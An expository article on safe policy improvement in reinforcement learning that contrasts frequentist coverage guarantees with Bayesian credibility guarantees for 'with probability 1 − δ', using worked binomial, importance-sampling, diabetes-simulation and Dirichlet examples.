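# Frequentist and Bayesian meanings of "with probability 1 − δ" in safe policy improvement

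## Safe policy improvement and the two probabilities called δ

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning how to act from rewards. Someone has a policy, or way of making decisions, and a log of how its decisions turned out. They want a better policy but can't experiment, so they have to rely on the log. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe the aim as using the log alone to train a policy that does at least as well as the one that produced the log.

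The problem arises wherever a bad decision rule loses money or harms health. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, mention online marketing, inventory control, health informatics and computational finance. In their typical case, a manager has a batch of data from the current strategy and won't normally allow an untested strategy without some assurance about how it compares.

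A finite log can't prove that a new policy is better than the old one, because the log may favor the new policy by chance. Safe policy improvement methods therefore guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the old one "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number, such as 0.05, that the user picks. Researchers use this phrase in two senses. Some mean that if logs were collected repeatedly, the method would return a worse policy at most a fraction δ of the time. Others mean that the new policy has at most a probability δ of being worse, given the log actually collected.

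### The parts of the problem

The environment, M, is the true process that determines what follows each action. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's condition, the action a treatment and the reward a measure of recovery. M is fixed, but its transition probabilities are unknown.

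A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, possibly at random. The baseline policy, π_b, is the one already in use. The performance of a policy is the total reward it earns on average in the environment:

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The dataset D is the fixed log of states, actions and rewards. A method computes a policy from D and the baseline.

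That policy may be the baseline. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) returns "No Solution Found" when its candidate policy fails a test. Petrik and colleagues think an all-or-nothing choice wastes data when the log covers some states well and others badly, so their method can use a new policy in the well-covered states and the baseline elsewhere. Laroche and colleagues similarly keep the baseline's probabilities for any action with too few examples in the log.

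A method fails when it returns a new policy whose true performance is below the baseline's. Keeping the baseline never counts as failure, even if the method misses a large improvement. A method that always kept the baseline would therefore have a failure probability of zero in every sense of "probability", but it would be useless because it would never improve on the baseline.

The formal statement has hardly changed over the years. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require a new policy π′ that satisfies

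Pr( ρ(π′, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is a slack term, the shortfall that the user is willing to overlook. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give almost the same line. In both papers "Pr" stands bare, with nothing to show what is random. The reader has to work that out from the rest of the method. Galesloot and colleagues rely on concentration inequalities, which are theorems, such as Hoeffding's, that limit how far an average of samples is likely to lie from its true mean. Theorems of that kind treat the samples as random and the mean as fixed, which points to the frequentist reading.

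### What varies and what stays fixed

The inequality contains two things that could be random. The new policy depends on D, and the performance of any policy depends on M.

A frequentist holds M fixed and lets D vary. If the hospital could collect its log again, different patients would walk in, and the method might return a different policy. Some of those logs would mislead it. The coverage guarantee limits their share:

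P_D[ failure | M ] ≤ δ for every M

The words "for every M" are needed because nobody knows which environment is the real one, so the limit has to hold in every environment that the method's assumptions allow.

A Bayesian holds D fixed, since it has already happened, and treats M as the uncertain quantity. The analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over environments that describes what the analyst believes before looking at the log. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior weight of each environment by the probability that this environment would have produced D, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The outcome is the posterior. The credibility guarantee is a statement about it:

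P_M[ failure | D ] ≤ δ

There is one true environment M, and the posterior describes what the analyst knows about it, so M need not be physically random.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove both a frequentist theorem and a Bayesian one. Both concern the event that a computed lower estimate lies below the true value for every policy. The frequentist theorem takes the probability of this event over datasets given the true environment, while the Bayesian theorem takes it over environments given the dataset. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, also treat both meanings. They focus on the Bayesian one, where the percentile criterion picks the policy whose performance is highest at a fixed low percentile of the distribution over environments. When they restate their key assumption in frequentist terms, they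 tell the reader to "note the change in random variables".

Every case can be placed in a table with a column for each possible environment and a row for each possible dataset. For a fixed method, each cell is either a failure or not. A cell is a failure if the policy the method returns from that row's dataset is worse than the baseline in that column's environment.

Each column gives the probability of every dataset in one environment, so it adds up to 1. The coverage guarantee means that in every column the failure cells add up to at most δ, and it needs no prior. A row's total has no meaning until the analyst weights each column by the prior and rescales the row, which gives the posterior for that dataset. The credibility guarantee means that, after rescaling, the failure cells in the observed dataset's row add up to at most δ. A method that gives this guarantee for every possible dataset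 must meet the limit in every row.

The same argument often proves both guarantees. The analyst builds an ambiguity set, a set of environments that the data leave plausible, and looks for a policy that is at least as good as the baseline in every one of them. The new policy can then fail only if the true environment lies outside the set, so if that has probability at most δ, failure does too. This argument holds whether D or M is random.

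The frequentist and Bayesian versions differ in how the analyst makes the set big enough. Petrik and Russell's frequentist version centers the set on the transition frequencies in the log, with a radius from Hoeffding's inequality. Their Bayesian version samples many environments from the posterior and takes the smallest set around the posterior mean that captures enough of them. In the 2016 paper, Petrik and colleagues define a safe policy without using probability. They assume that the set contains the true environment, and δ enters through that assumption when the set comes from samples.

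The same distinction applies to the bounds that many methods compute along the way. A lower confidence bound on performance is calculated from the data by a procedure that, in at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets, gives a number no higher than the true performance. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) likewise defines confidence intervals by the proportion of repeated samples in which they contain the true value. A lower credible bound is a number that the true performance reaches or exceeds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, given the observed dataset.

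### Twenty trials of a new action

A small example shows how the two guarantees can differ. It has one state and two actions. The baseline always takes the old action, which is known to succeed exactly half the time. The log also holds 20 trials of a new action with an unknown success rate θ. An environment is then a value of θ, a dataset can be summarized by the number of successes in the 20 trials, and performance is the success rate. Failure means adopting the new action when θ is below one half.

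Medical researchers use much the same set-up. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* covers trials in which every patient gets the new treatment and researchers compare its response rate with a fixed target, usually taken from historical data on the standard treatment.

With δ = 0.05, the frequentist rule adopts the new action after k or more successes in 20 trials, where k is the smallest number that keeps the coverage guarantee. In the column for a given θ, the failure probability is the binomial chance of k or more successes. That chance rises with θ, so among the columns where adoption is a mistake, it is highest just below θ = 1/2. The calculation is easy at one half, because all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of successes and failures are equally likely. Of these, 21,700 (2.1%) contain at least 15 successes. Including the 38,760 with exactly 14 would bring the total to 60,460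 (5.8%), which exceeds the 5% limit, so this exact binomial test adopts the new action after 15 or more successes.

The rate jumps from 5.8% to 2.1% because successes are whole numbers. No threshold gives exactly 5%, so a frequentist who may not exceed that limit must accept a lower rate. The gap between the limit and the true rate tends to shrink with larger samples. In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, for example, a test designed for 40 children at the 5% level has a true error rate of 4.3%.

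The Bayesian needs a prior. A uniform prior treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After x successes in 20 trials, the posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 21 − x. The posterior probability that θ is below one half equals the chance of at least x + 1 heads in 21 flips of a fair coin, so it can be found without an integral. For x = 14, that is 82,160 of 2,097,152 possible sequences, or 3.9%, which makes the posterior probability that the new action is an improvement 96.1%. This is high enough to adopt the new action, but the 90.5% after 13 successes is not, so the Bayesian adopts it only after 14 or more successes.

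| Successes in 20 trials | Chance of at least this many when θ is one half | Posterior probability that θ is below one half, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| 14 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

*The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* helps explain why the two columns of figures are fairly close. It considers a single normally distributed measurement with a very spread-out prior. In that case, the one-sided p-value (the frequentist figure) equals the posterior probability that the true effect has the opposite sign to the measured one. With yes-or-no data and a uniform prior, the two figures differ slightly, and here the difference is enough to put one below 5% and the other above it.

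Suppose the log shows 14 successes. The 95% lower confidence bound on θ is then about 0.492, just below the baseline, and the 95% lower credible bound is about 0.513, just above it. The frequentist therefore keeps the old action and the Bayesian switches, even though both use the same data and the same δ and both calculate correctly.

The frequentist would correctly object that the Bayesian's rule breaks the 5% limit, because when θ is just below one half, the rule goes wrong in 5.8% of datasets. The Bayesian can reply that those datasets include ones with 15 or more successes, which did not occur, and that given the observed log, the probability that θ is below one half is 3.9%. The two percentages are sums over different cells of the table.

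The breach matters little here. The 14-success rule exceeds the limit only when θ lies between about 0.492 and 0.5, where the new action is worse by less than one percentage point. If θ is 0.4, a difference that somebody might notice, the rule adopts the new action in only about 0.65% of datasets. If the user sets the slack ζ to 0.01, so that a shortfall of up to one point doesn't count, the worst error rate drops to 4.8% and the rule satisfies the coverage guarantee. This conclusion depends on the uniform prior, though. A prior that favoured the new action could lower the Bayesian threshold to 13 or below, and a threshold of 13 already means an error rate of up to 13.2%.

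Both guarantees concern expected performance, which is an average over many patients, and give no such assurance about the next patient. Suppose θ is 0.6, so that switching is right. If we try each action once, independently, the new one fails while the old one succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A 95% guarantee of either kind is compatible with that.

Both inequalities also compare the new policy only with the baseline. If the baseline harms people, a new policy that harms them equally often satisfies both inequalities. Galesloot and colleagues make this point about Laroche and colleagues' method, which assumes the baseline is safe. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes actions that are too likely to lead to states someone has marked as unsafe. The shield has its own confidence level, with its own δ.

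## The frequentist position: δ limits how often the method errs

To a frequentist, δ describes the method by limiting how often it errs. Once the log has been collected, the new policy is either worse than the baseline or it isn't, and a frequentist doesn't assign a probability to either outcome.

### Neyman's rules of behavior

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out much of the theory behind this view in the 1930s. He restated it in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977), in reply to critics who preferred subjective probabilities. He starts from the fact that some events happen with stable relative frequencies. The statistician guesses the chance mechanism that produces these frequencies, then uses it to derive rules for adjusting actions to observations. Neyman called this "inductive behavior", in contrast to the "inductive reasoning" of his rival R. A. Fisher,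 who thought that data could supply a measure of confidence in a hypothesis.

On this account, a 95% method is a rule for acting, justified because people who follow it will go wrong at most 5% of the time. They don't have to feel 95% sure of anything. If a company applies 95% methods to 1,000 unrelated problems, it should expect at most about 50 failures, whatever the environments are like.

Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished two errors that a test can make. They told the researcher to decide which error is more important to avoid, keep its probability low, and then make the other error as rare as possible. In safe policy improvement, the more important error is adopting a policy worse than the baseline, and δ limits its probability. The other error is keeping the baseline when a better policy was available. Neyman accepts that the ranking of the errors depends on the researcher's subjective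 attitude, and he places the definition of success outside mathematics. His theory therefore leaves room for personal judgment, but only in choosing what to guard against and how strictly.

The Bayesian statistician Bruno de Finetti called it "quite untenable" to hold the error rate at a fixed value such as 1% or 5%. He also attacked the minimax rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss. Neyman defended minimax by saying that he and Pearson never treated it as dogma and only studied procedures that might suit somebody's needs. That is a fair defense of offering such rules, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.001.

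### Judging a policy without running it

Thomas and colleagues' 2015 policy improvement algorithm is a rule of Neyman's kind. The user supplies δ and a performance level ρ₋ that the new policy must reach. In safe policy improvement, ρ₋ is the baseline's performance. The log consists of n trajectories, each a complete run of states, actions and rewards, such as one patient's course of treatment. A trajectory's return R is its total reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

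The baseline produced these trajectories, and the user wants to know how a different policy π would have done. The algorithm gets from one to the other by importance sampling, which gives more weight to the trajectories that π would have produced more often. The weight of a trajectory is a product over its steps:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the baseline gives a drug with probability 0.2 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.6. A patient who received the drug at each of two visits has a weight of (0.6/0.2)² = 9. The importance-weighted return is X = wR, where w is the weight and R is the return.

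The average of X is exactly the performance of the new policy. The probability of a trajectory τ is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Both policies face the same environment, so its factors cancel in the ratio, and w equals Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b). Hence

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ | π_b) · R(τ) · Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · R(τ) = ρ(π)

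where the sums run over all trajectories. The transition probabilities are the part of the environment that nobody knows, and the calculation never needs them. This is why the method can do without a prior over environments, and even without a model of one.

The weights multiply across steps, so importance-weighted returns can become very large. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gives the example of a ten-step trajectory in which the logging policy chose each action with probability around 0.1. Its importance-weighted return can be on the order of 10¹⁰, although no actual return exceeds 1.

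*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how loose Hoeffding's inequality becomes when importance-weighted returns have a very wide possible range. The paper uses 100,000 simulated trajectories of the standard mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the average, where b is the largest possible value and n is the number of trajectories. The resulting 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, even though the quantity being bounded can't be negative.

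### The truncated bound

Their solution is to cap the values. They pick a threshold c and replace each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs that could arise,

ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n)

where Ȳ is the average of the capped values and s² is their sample variance.

The proof relies on the fact that capping can lower the true average but never raise it, so a valid lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on ρ(π). Dividing the capped values by c puts them between 0 and 1, so an inequality that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009 applies. Multiplying through by c gives the formula. The inequality uses the observed variance, so the bound is tighter when the values vary less. The same argument doesn't give an upper bound on ρ(π), because an upper bound on the capped average may lie below the true average.

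Lowering the cap c discards more real value, but raising it inflates the second term. With c = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is only about 0.009. Without an effective cap, the bound on the mountain-car data falls to −129,703. The theorem requires c to be independent of the values it caps, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest. Their bound on the mountain-car data was 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191. The best of the three older inequalities they tried gave 0.055.

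### The test and its error rate

The policy improvement algorithm uses a fifth of the log to find one candidate policy and keeps the rest for testing. It computes the truncated bound for the candidate from the test data. If the bound is at least ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

If the candidate's true performance is below ρ₋, it can pass only when its lower bound is at least ρ₋, and therefore above its true performance. By the theorem, this happens in at most a fraction δ of logs. This is a coverage guarantee because the argument holds whichever environment is the real one, although the paper also describes calling a policy "safe" as a statement of belief.

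The argument also doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial on tests of this type, points out that any way of choosing the candidate works if it doesn't use the test data. The tutorial's own search doubles the width of a confidence interval when predicting whether a candidate will pass, which the tutorial calls "a hack". The candidate could even come from a Bayesian model with an absurd prior. A bad search makes the method refuse more often, but it can't push the failure rate above δ.

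Thomas and colleagues used artificial data to check how often the bound errs. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose long upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed a 95% lower bound on the mean and counted how often it exceeded the true mean of 100. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials.

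The user allowed the bound to exceed the true mean in 5% of samples, but it never did, which means that it is lower than it needs to be. Some of this slack is unavoidable because the bound has to hold for every distribution of non-negative values, not just this one. If the bound is too low, a candidate that is better than the baseline fails the test and the improvement is missed. The same experiment included two approximate methods, Student's t-test and a bootstrap, which estimates the spread of an average by resampling the data. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout and the t-test's rose towards 5%, but for some distributions either method can exceed that limit.

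The limit δ also applies to a single run of the method. The 2015 paper proposes rerunning the algorithm as data arrive, and it originally limited the chance of any error over k runs to 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. If someone runs a method with δ = 5% every month for a year, the chance of at least one error is therefore at most 60%. If the runs were independent, the limit would be 46%, but they share data, and Thomas left open whether the lower limit holds.

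### Constraining the algorithm

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach from policy improvement to machine learning in general. The framework is called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. *Science* published a more developed version in 2019.

Machine learning usually starts from a set of possible solutions and looks for the one that scores best. A Seldonian designer looks for an algorithm instead. An algorithm a is a function that takes a dataset D and returns a solution a(D), and the designer wants the best algorithm that satisfies

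Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g is a user-chosen measure of undesirable behavior, and a positive value means the solution behaves unacceptably. Setting g(π) = ρ(π_b) − ρ(π) gives safe policy improvement.

In the 2019 version of *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues state that D is the only source of randomness in the constraint, which makes it a coverage guarantee. They rejected two other ways of writing it. The first requires that a given solution be safe with probability 1 − δ, which they consider meaningless because a fixed solution is either safe or not, so the probability is 0 or 1. The second requires that the algorithm's belief in the solution's safety, given the data, be at least 1 − δ. Their main objection is that an algorithm could satisfy this and still return unsafe solutions most of the time. With many solutions to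 choose from, it may pick one that looks safe only by luck, and the error rate can reach δ times the number of solutions. They derive this for measures of belief based on concentration inequalities, so the objection doesn't automatically carry over to a posterior, which comes from a prior and Bayes' rule.

### The diabetes simulation

Thomas and colleagues tried the framework on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient uses a formula to work out how much insulin to inject:

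dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

The numbers CF and CR differ from person to person and need tuning. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much makes it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The researchers used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early testing. Their main experiment simulated one adult who ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times.

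In the baseline, a physician sets a range for each of two numbers, and each day the patient uses a pair drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm could switch to any of 27 narrower distributions, each covering a quarter of the original area. The constraint, with δ = 0.05, was that the switch must not increase low blood sugar. The researchers describe 0.05 as a small value, chosen because safety is critical. But 0.05 is also the conventional value when very little is at stake, which gives some support to de Finetti's complaint.

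The experiment consisted of 200 trials, each with newly simulated data from the same patient, so M was fixed and D varied, as in the coverage guarantee. The algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement with only a month of data, and with about 180 days it always did. An otherwise similar algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its reward function penalized it. With about 75 days of data, that algorithm was also safe at least 95% of the time.

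Two hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well within the limit. However, the algorithm was what Thomas and colleagues call "quasi-Seldonian" rather than strictly Seldonian, because it used Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. It also used a second, imperfect simulator to reduce the noise in its estimates. Without this simulator, failures were more frequent but still well below 5%. The experiment therefore shows that a method of this type can be useful with a realistic amount of data, but it doesn't test the 2015 bound, which relies on few assumptions.

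The problem was also easier than mountain car. The settings were chosen at random once a day, so there was no long product of weights. Apart from the noise reduction, the estimate for a candidate was an average over the days whose settings fell inside the candidate's quarter of the range.

Other runs, with 32 trials each, used different constraints. In one, the algorithm had to avoid lowering the expected return, as in ordinary safe policy improvement, and it succeeded in every trial. In another, it had to avoid increasing the time spent with high blood sugar. The researchers checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either break this constraint or lower the expected return. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial.

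### A standard for people who disagree

The usual argument for coverage is that the people affected by a new policy don't share a prior. A company may think its new dosing rule is probably better, while a regulator has seen many such rules disappoint. If the guarantee depended on a prior, they would first have to agree on one. A coverage guarantee doesn't require this agreement because, if its assumptions hold, it applies both in the environment the company expects and in the one the regulator fears.

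The regulator, or anyone else who doubts the guarantee, can also check it by picking an environment, simulating thousands of logs from it and counting the failures. A failure rate clearly above δ in a single allowed environment would refute the guarantee.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that users need less expertise with a frequentist constraint. The designer must satisfy the constraint before anyone applies the algorithm, so a doctor who uses it needs to recognize bad outcomes but doesn't need to know statistics or which policies cause those outcomes. A Bayesian method would require someone to choose a prior for each application, and the doctor may be the only person who knows enough to choose it.

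Despite these advantages, a rule that must hold in the worst allowed environment will usually be more cautious than necessary in the actual one, as the gamma experiment showed.

### What the guarantee still assumes

A coverage guarantee holds only where its proof does, and the proof for the truncated bound needs several things to be true.

The environment must stay the same, because the transition probabilities cancel only if the new policy will face the environment that produced the log. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when this fails, and they mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because users change. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose a policy is better than the baseline in winter and worse in summer, and the log covers only winter. As the log grows, the bound approaches the policy's winter performance,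 and the method will adopt the policy for the summer with nearly every possible log. The failure rate is then close to 100%, whatever δ is. The trajectories must also be independent, which they aren't if, say, one outbreak of flu affects half the patients.

The user must know the baseline's action probabilities, since they are the denominators of the weights. An advertising system can record them, but doctors don't normally write down how likely they were to prescribe each treatment. If the log gives 0.1 for a choice whose true probability was 0.2, the weight is twice what it should be, and ten such errors in one trajectory make it 1,024 times too large. The lower bound can then exceed the true performance far more often than δ allows.

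A related assumption is that the new policy takes only actions that the baseline also took. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound remains valid without it. The log contains no information about actions the baseline never took, but returns can't be negative after rescaling, so the missing trajectories can only make the estimate too low. The method may therefore reject a good policy, but the missing data won't make it accept a bad one.

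Returns must also have a known minimum, because the proof requires nonnegative values. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a disaster much worse than the assumed minimum. About 61% of logs with 500 runs will contain no disaster, and the bound calculated from them will not account for the risk.

### Certifying the data instead

Recent work in this tradition avoids some of these assumptions by giving a different guarantee. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider logs without a record of how dangerous each step was. People can compare two short clips and say which looks safer, and they can occasionally judge whether a whole trajectory exceeded its safety budget. The method learns a safety score from the comparisons, keeps the trajectories with the highest scores and trains a policy to imitate them. It certifies that at most a fraction α of the trajectories it keeps are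 unsafe, with an error probability of at most δ.

The certificate comes from 200 yes-or-no labels on trajectories drawn at random from the log. The strictest threshold selects the top 15%, which contains about 30 of the labeled trajectories. Haroon and Fleming use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. If just over a quarter of a large selection were unsafe, a random 30 would include four or fewer unsafe trajectories about 9.8% of the time, and five or fewer about 20% of the time. Since δ is 0.1, the selection passes only with four or fewer unsafe trajectories. After each pass, the method tries a looser threshold, until one fails. It can issue a false certificate only by passing the first bad selection it tests, so the error rate of the whole sequence stays within δ. If the strictest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

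This argument requires a random sample, correct labels and a score fixed before sampling. Because it concerns a finite set of trajectories that already exists, it doesn't require a stable environment, known action probabilities or bounded returns, but it also guarantees nothing about the policy. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the method issued certificates on four, while its policies stayed within the safety budget on twelve. On a swimming task, the selection was only 14.5% unsafe, yet the policy trained on it had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also bounded the policies' expected costs, and the bound met the budget on ten tasks, but they had to run the policies to get it, which safe policy improvement is meant to avoid.

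The experiments tested the coverage guarantee by redrawing the labeled sample 2,000 times for each task and sample size. The method issued false certificates in at most 7.8% of the draws for any task and sample size, below the 10% limit. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, however, it issued a certificate in under 1% of the draws, and all of those certificates were false. This doesn't break the guarantee, because δ limits false certificates as a share of all draws, including those in which the method refuses to issue one.

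The same is true of the 2015 algorithm, which can return "No Solution Found". When a method does return a policy, the chance that it is wrong can be as high as δ divided by the probability that it returns one. With δ = 0.1, a method that returns a policy half the time may be wrong in up to 20% of those cases. If it returns a policy a tenth of the time, it may be wrong in all of them.

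## The Bayesian position: δ limits doubt about this policy given this dataset

A hospital that uses one of these methods has one log and must decide whether to adopt one proposed policy. Bayesians argue that it needs to know the posterior probability that this policy is worse than the baseline. If that probability is low enough, it doesn't matter how the method would have handled other logs.

An analyst can easily estimate the posterior probability of failure by drawing, say, 10,000 environments from the posterior and computing the performance of both policies in each one. If the new policy is worse in 300 of them, the probability is about 3%.

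### The percentile criterion

Counting in this way checks a policy that someone already has. To search for a policy, Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion:

maximize y over π and y, subject to P_M[ ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

For each policy, the largest y that satisfies the constraint is the policy's lower credible bound. The criterion picks the policy with the highest bound. Setting δ to 0.5 maximizes the median of the posterior distribution of performance, and lowering δ makes the choice more pessimistic. If the chosen policy's bound is at least the baseline's known performance, the policy has a credibility guarantee. If the baseline's performance is also uncertain, the analyst can use the same percentile of the posterior distribution of the difference in performance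 between the two policies.

The usual prior for the transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose an action can lead to k different states with probabilities p₁, …, p_k. A Dirichlet prior with parameters α₁, …, α_k has a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_k^(α_k − 1)

If the log contains nᵢ transitions to state i, the probability of those data is proportional to p₁^n₁ × … × p_k^n_k. Multiplying this by the prior density gives another Dirichlet density, with parameters αᵢ + nᵢ. Bayes' rule therefore adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters, which act like imaginary earlier observations. In the simplest version, each action in each state has its own Dirichlet distribution.

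The optimization is harder. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that some forms of the problem have efficient solutions and others are "highly intractable". With general uncertainty about transitions, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Suppose a clinic is considering a new treatment for two groups of patients. For each group, independently, the treatment has a 4% posterior probability of doing harm, and otherwise it helps. Let δ be 5%. If the clinic treats one group, the chance of harm is below 5%, so the 5th-percentile outcome is the full benefit. If it treats both, the chance of harming at least one is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so the 5th-percentile outcome includes harm to a group. Whether to treat one group therefore depends on whether the clinic treats the other.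 Ordinary planning algorithms are fast because they can choose the action in each state separately, given the value of the states that follow. The percentile criterion doesn't allow this, which makes it harder to optimize.

The 5th percentile of a policy's performance is much easier to maximize if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, with a normal prior. Performance is then a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal, so the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, which standard software can maximize efficiently.

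For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet prior, Delage and Mannor maximize an approximation to the posterior mean performance instead. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey that Mannor co-wrote, gives their guarantee that the resulting policy is within the order of 1/√(δN) of the best one by the percentile criterion, where N is the smallest number of times any state-action pair appears in the log. If even one pair is missing, N is zero and there is no guarantee. Logs in safe policy improvement often have such gaps.

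*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the criterion ignores both average performance and everything below the chosen percentile. With δ = 0.05, a 4% posterior probability that a policy kills patients counts no more than a 4% probability that it slightly delays their recovery. A coverage guarantee has the same defect, since it limits how often failures occur but not how bad they are. One alternative in the survey is to draw several environments from the posterior and average a policy's performance over the worst few, which accounts for how severe the losses are.

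### Safe estimates and credible sets

Petrik and Russell work with lower bounds that are easier to compute. They call an estimate ρ̃(π) of a policy's performance safe with probability 1 − δ if

P_M[ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π, M) | D ] ≥ 1 − δ

"Safe" here describes the estimate, not the policy. A terrible policy can have a safe estimate. That estimate will be low, so the user can keep the baseline or collect more data.

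They remark that the environment is random here, whereas a frequentist treats the dataset as random. The reminder is useful because Bayesians and frequentists use the same terms. For example, an exercise called "Percentile guarantees" in the introductory text *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the true environment as fixed and the ambiguity set as random, so its "percentile guarantee" is frequentist.

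Petrik and Russell build a credible ambiguity set for each action in each state, using transition probabilities drawn from the posterior. They average the draws and measure each draw's distance from the average as the sum of the absolute differences. They then choose the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction δ/SA of the draws, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The set contains every probability distribution within that radius of the average. Dividing δ by SA ensures that the posterior probability that at least one set excludes the true transition probabilities is at most δ.

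The theory makes the demanding assumption that there are enough draws for sampling error to be negligible. One experiment has 20 states, two actions and δ = 0.1, so each set may leave out only 0.25% of the posterior. The experiment used 1,000 draws, so the radius depends on the two or three most extreme ones.

### Counts of three, two and five

Their example has one action that can lead to three states. The log contains three transitions to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. With a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, which is flat over all possible lists of three probabilities, the posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6).

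Suppose the third state is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The value of the action is then p₃, the probability of reaching the third state. Its posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 7, because the two worthless states can be merged. The posterior probability that p₃ is below some number x equals the chance of at least six successes in 12 trials that each succeed with probability x. That chance is 5% when x is about 0.245, so the 95% lower credible bound on the action's value is about 0.245.

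Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower confidence bound from the observed frequency of 5/10:

0.5 − √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10) ) = 0.5 − 0.387 = 0.113

The credible bound is more than twice as high, but this comparison overstates the Bayesian method's advantage. Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any quantities between 0 and 1. These outcomes are yes-or-no, so an exact binomial bound is available. That bound is 0.222, the value of p₃ at which five or more successes in ten trials would have a 5% chance. Using it instead of Hoeffding's inequality closes over four-fifths of the gap without any prior.

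The shape of the ambiguity set also affects the bound. In Petrik and Russell's Hoeffding set, the radius for this one action at 95% is √(0.2 × ln(2³/0.05)) = 1.007. The distance counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the worst member of the set can move half the radius, about 0.504, away from the third state. That state's observed frequency is 0.5, so the lower bound is zero. The credible set has a radius of about 0.58 and gives a bound of about 0.17.

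| Method | 95% lower bound on p₃ |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding set for all three probabilities | 0 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for p₃ alone | 0.113 |
| Credible set for all three probabilities | 0.17 |
| Exact binomial bound for p₃ alone | 0.222 |
| Posterior percentile for p₃ alone | 0.245 |

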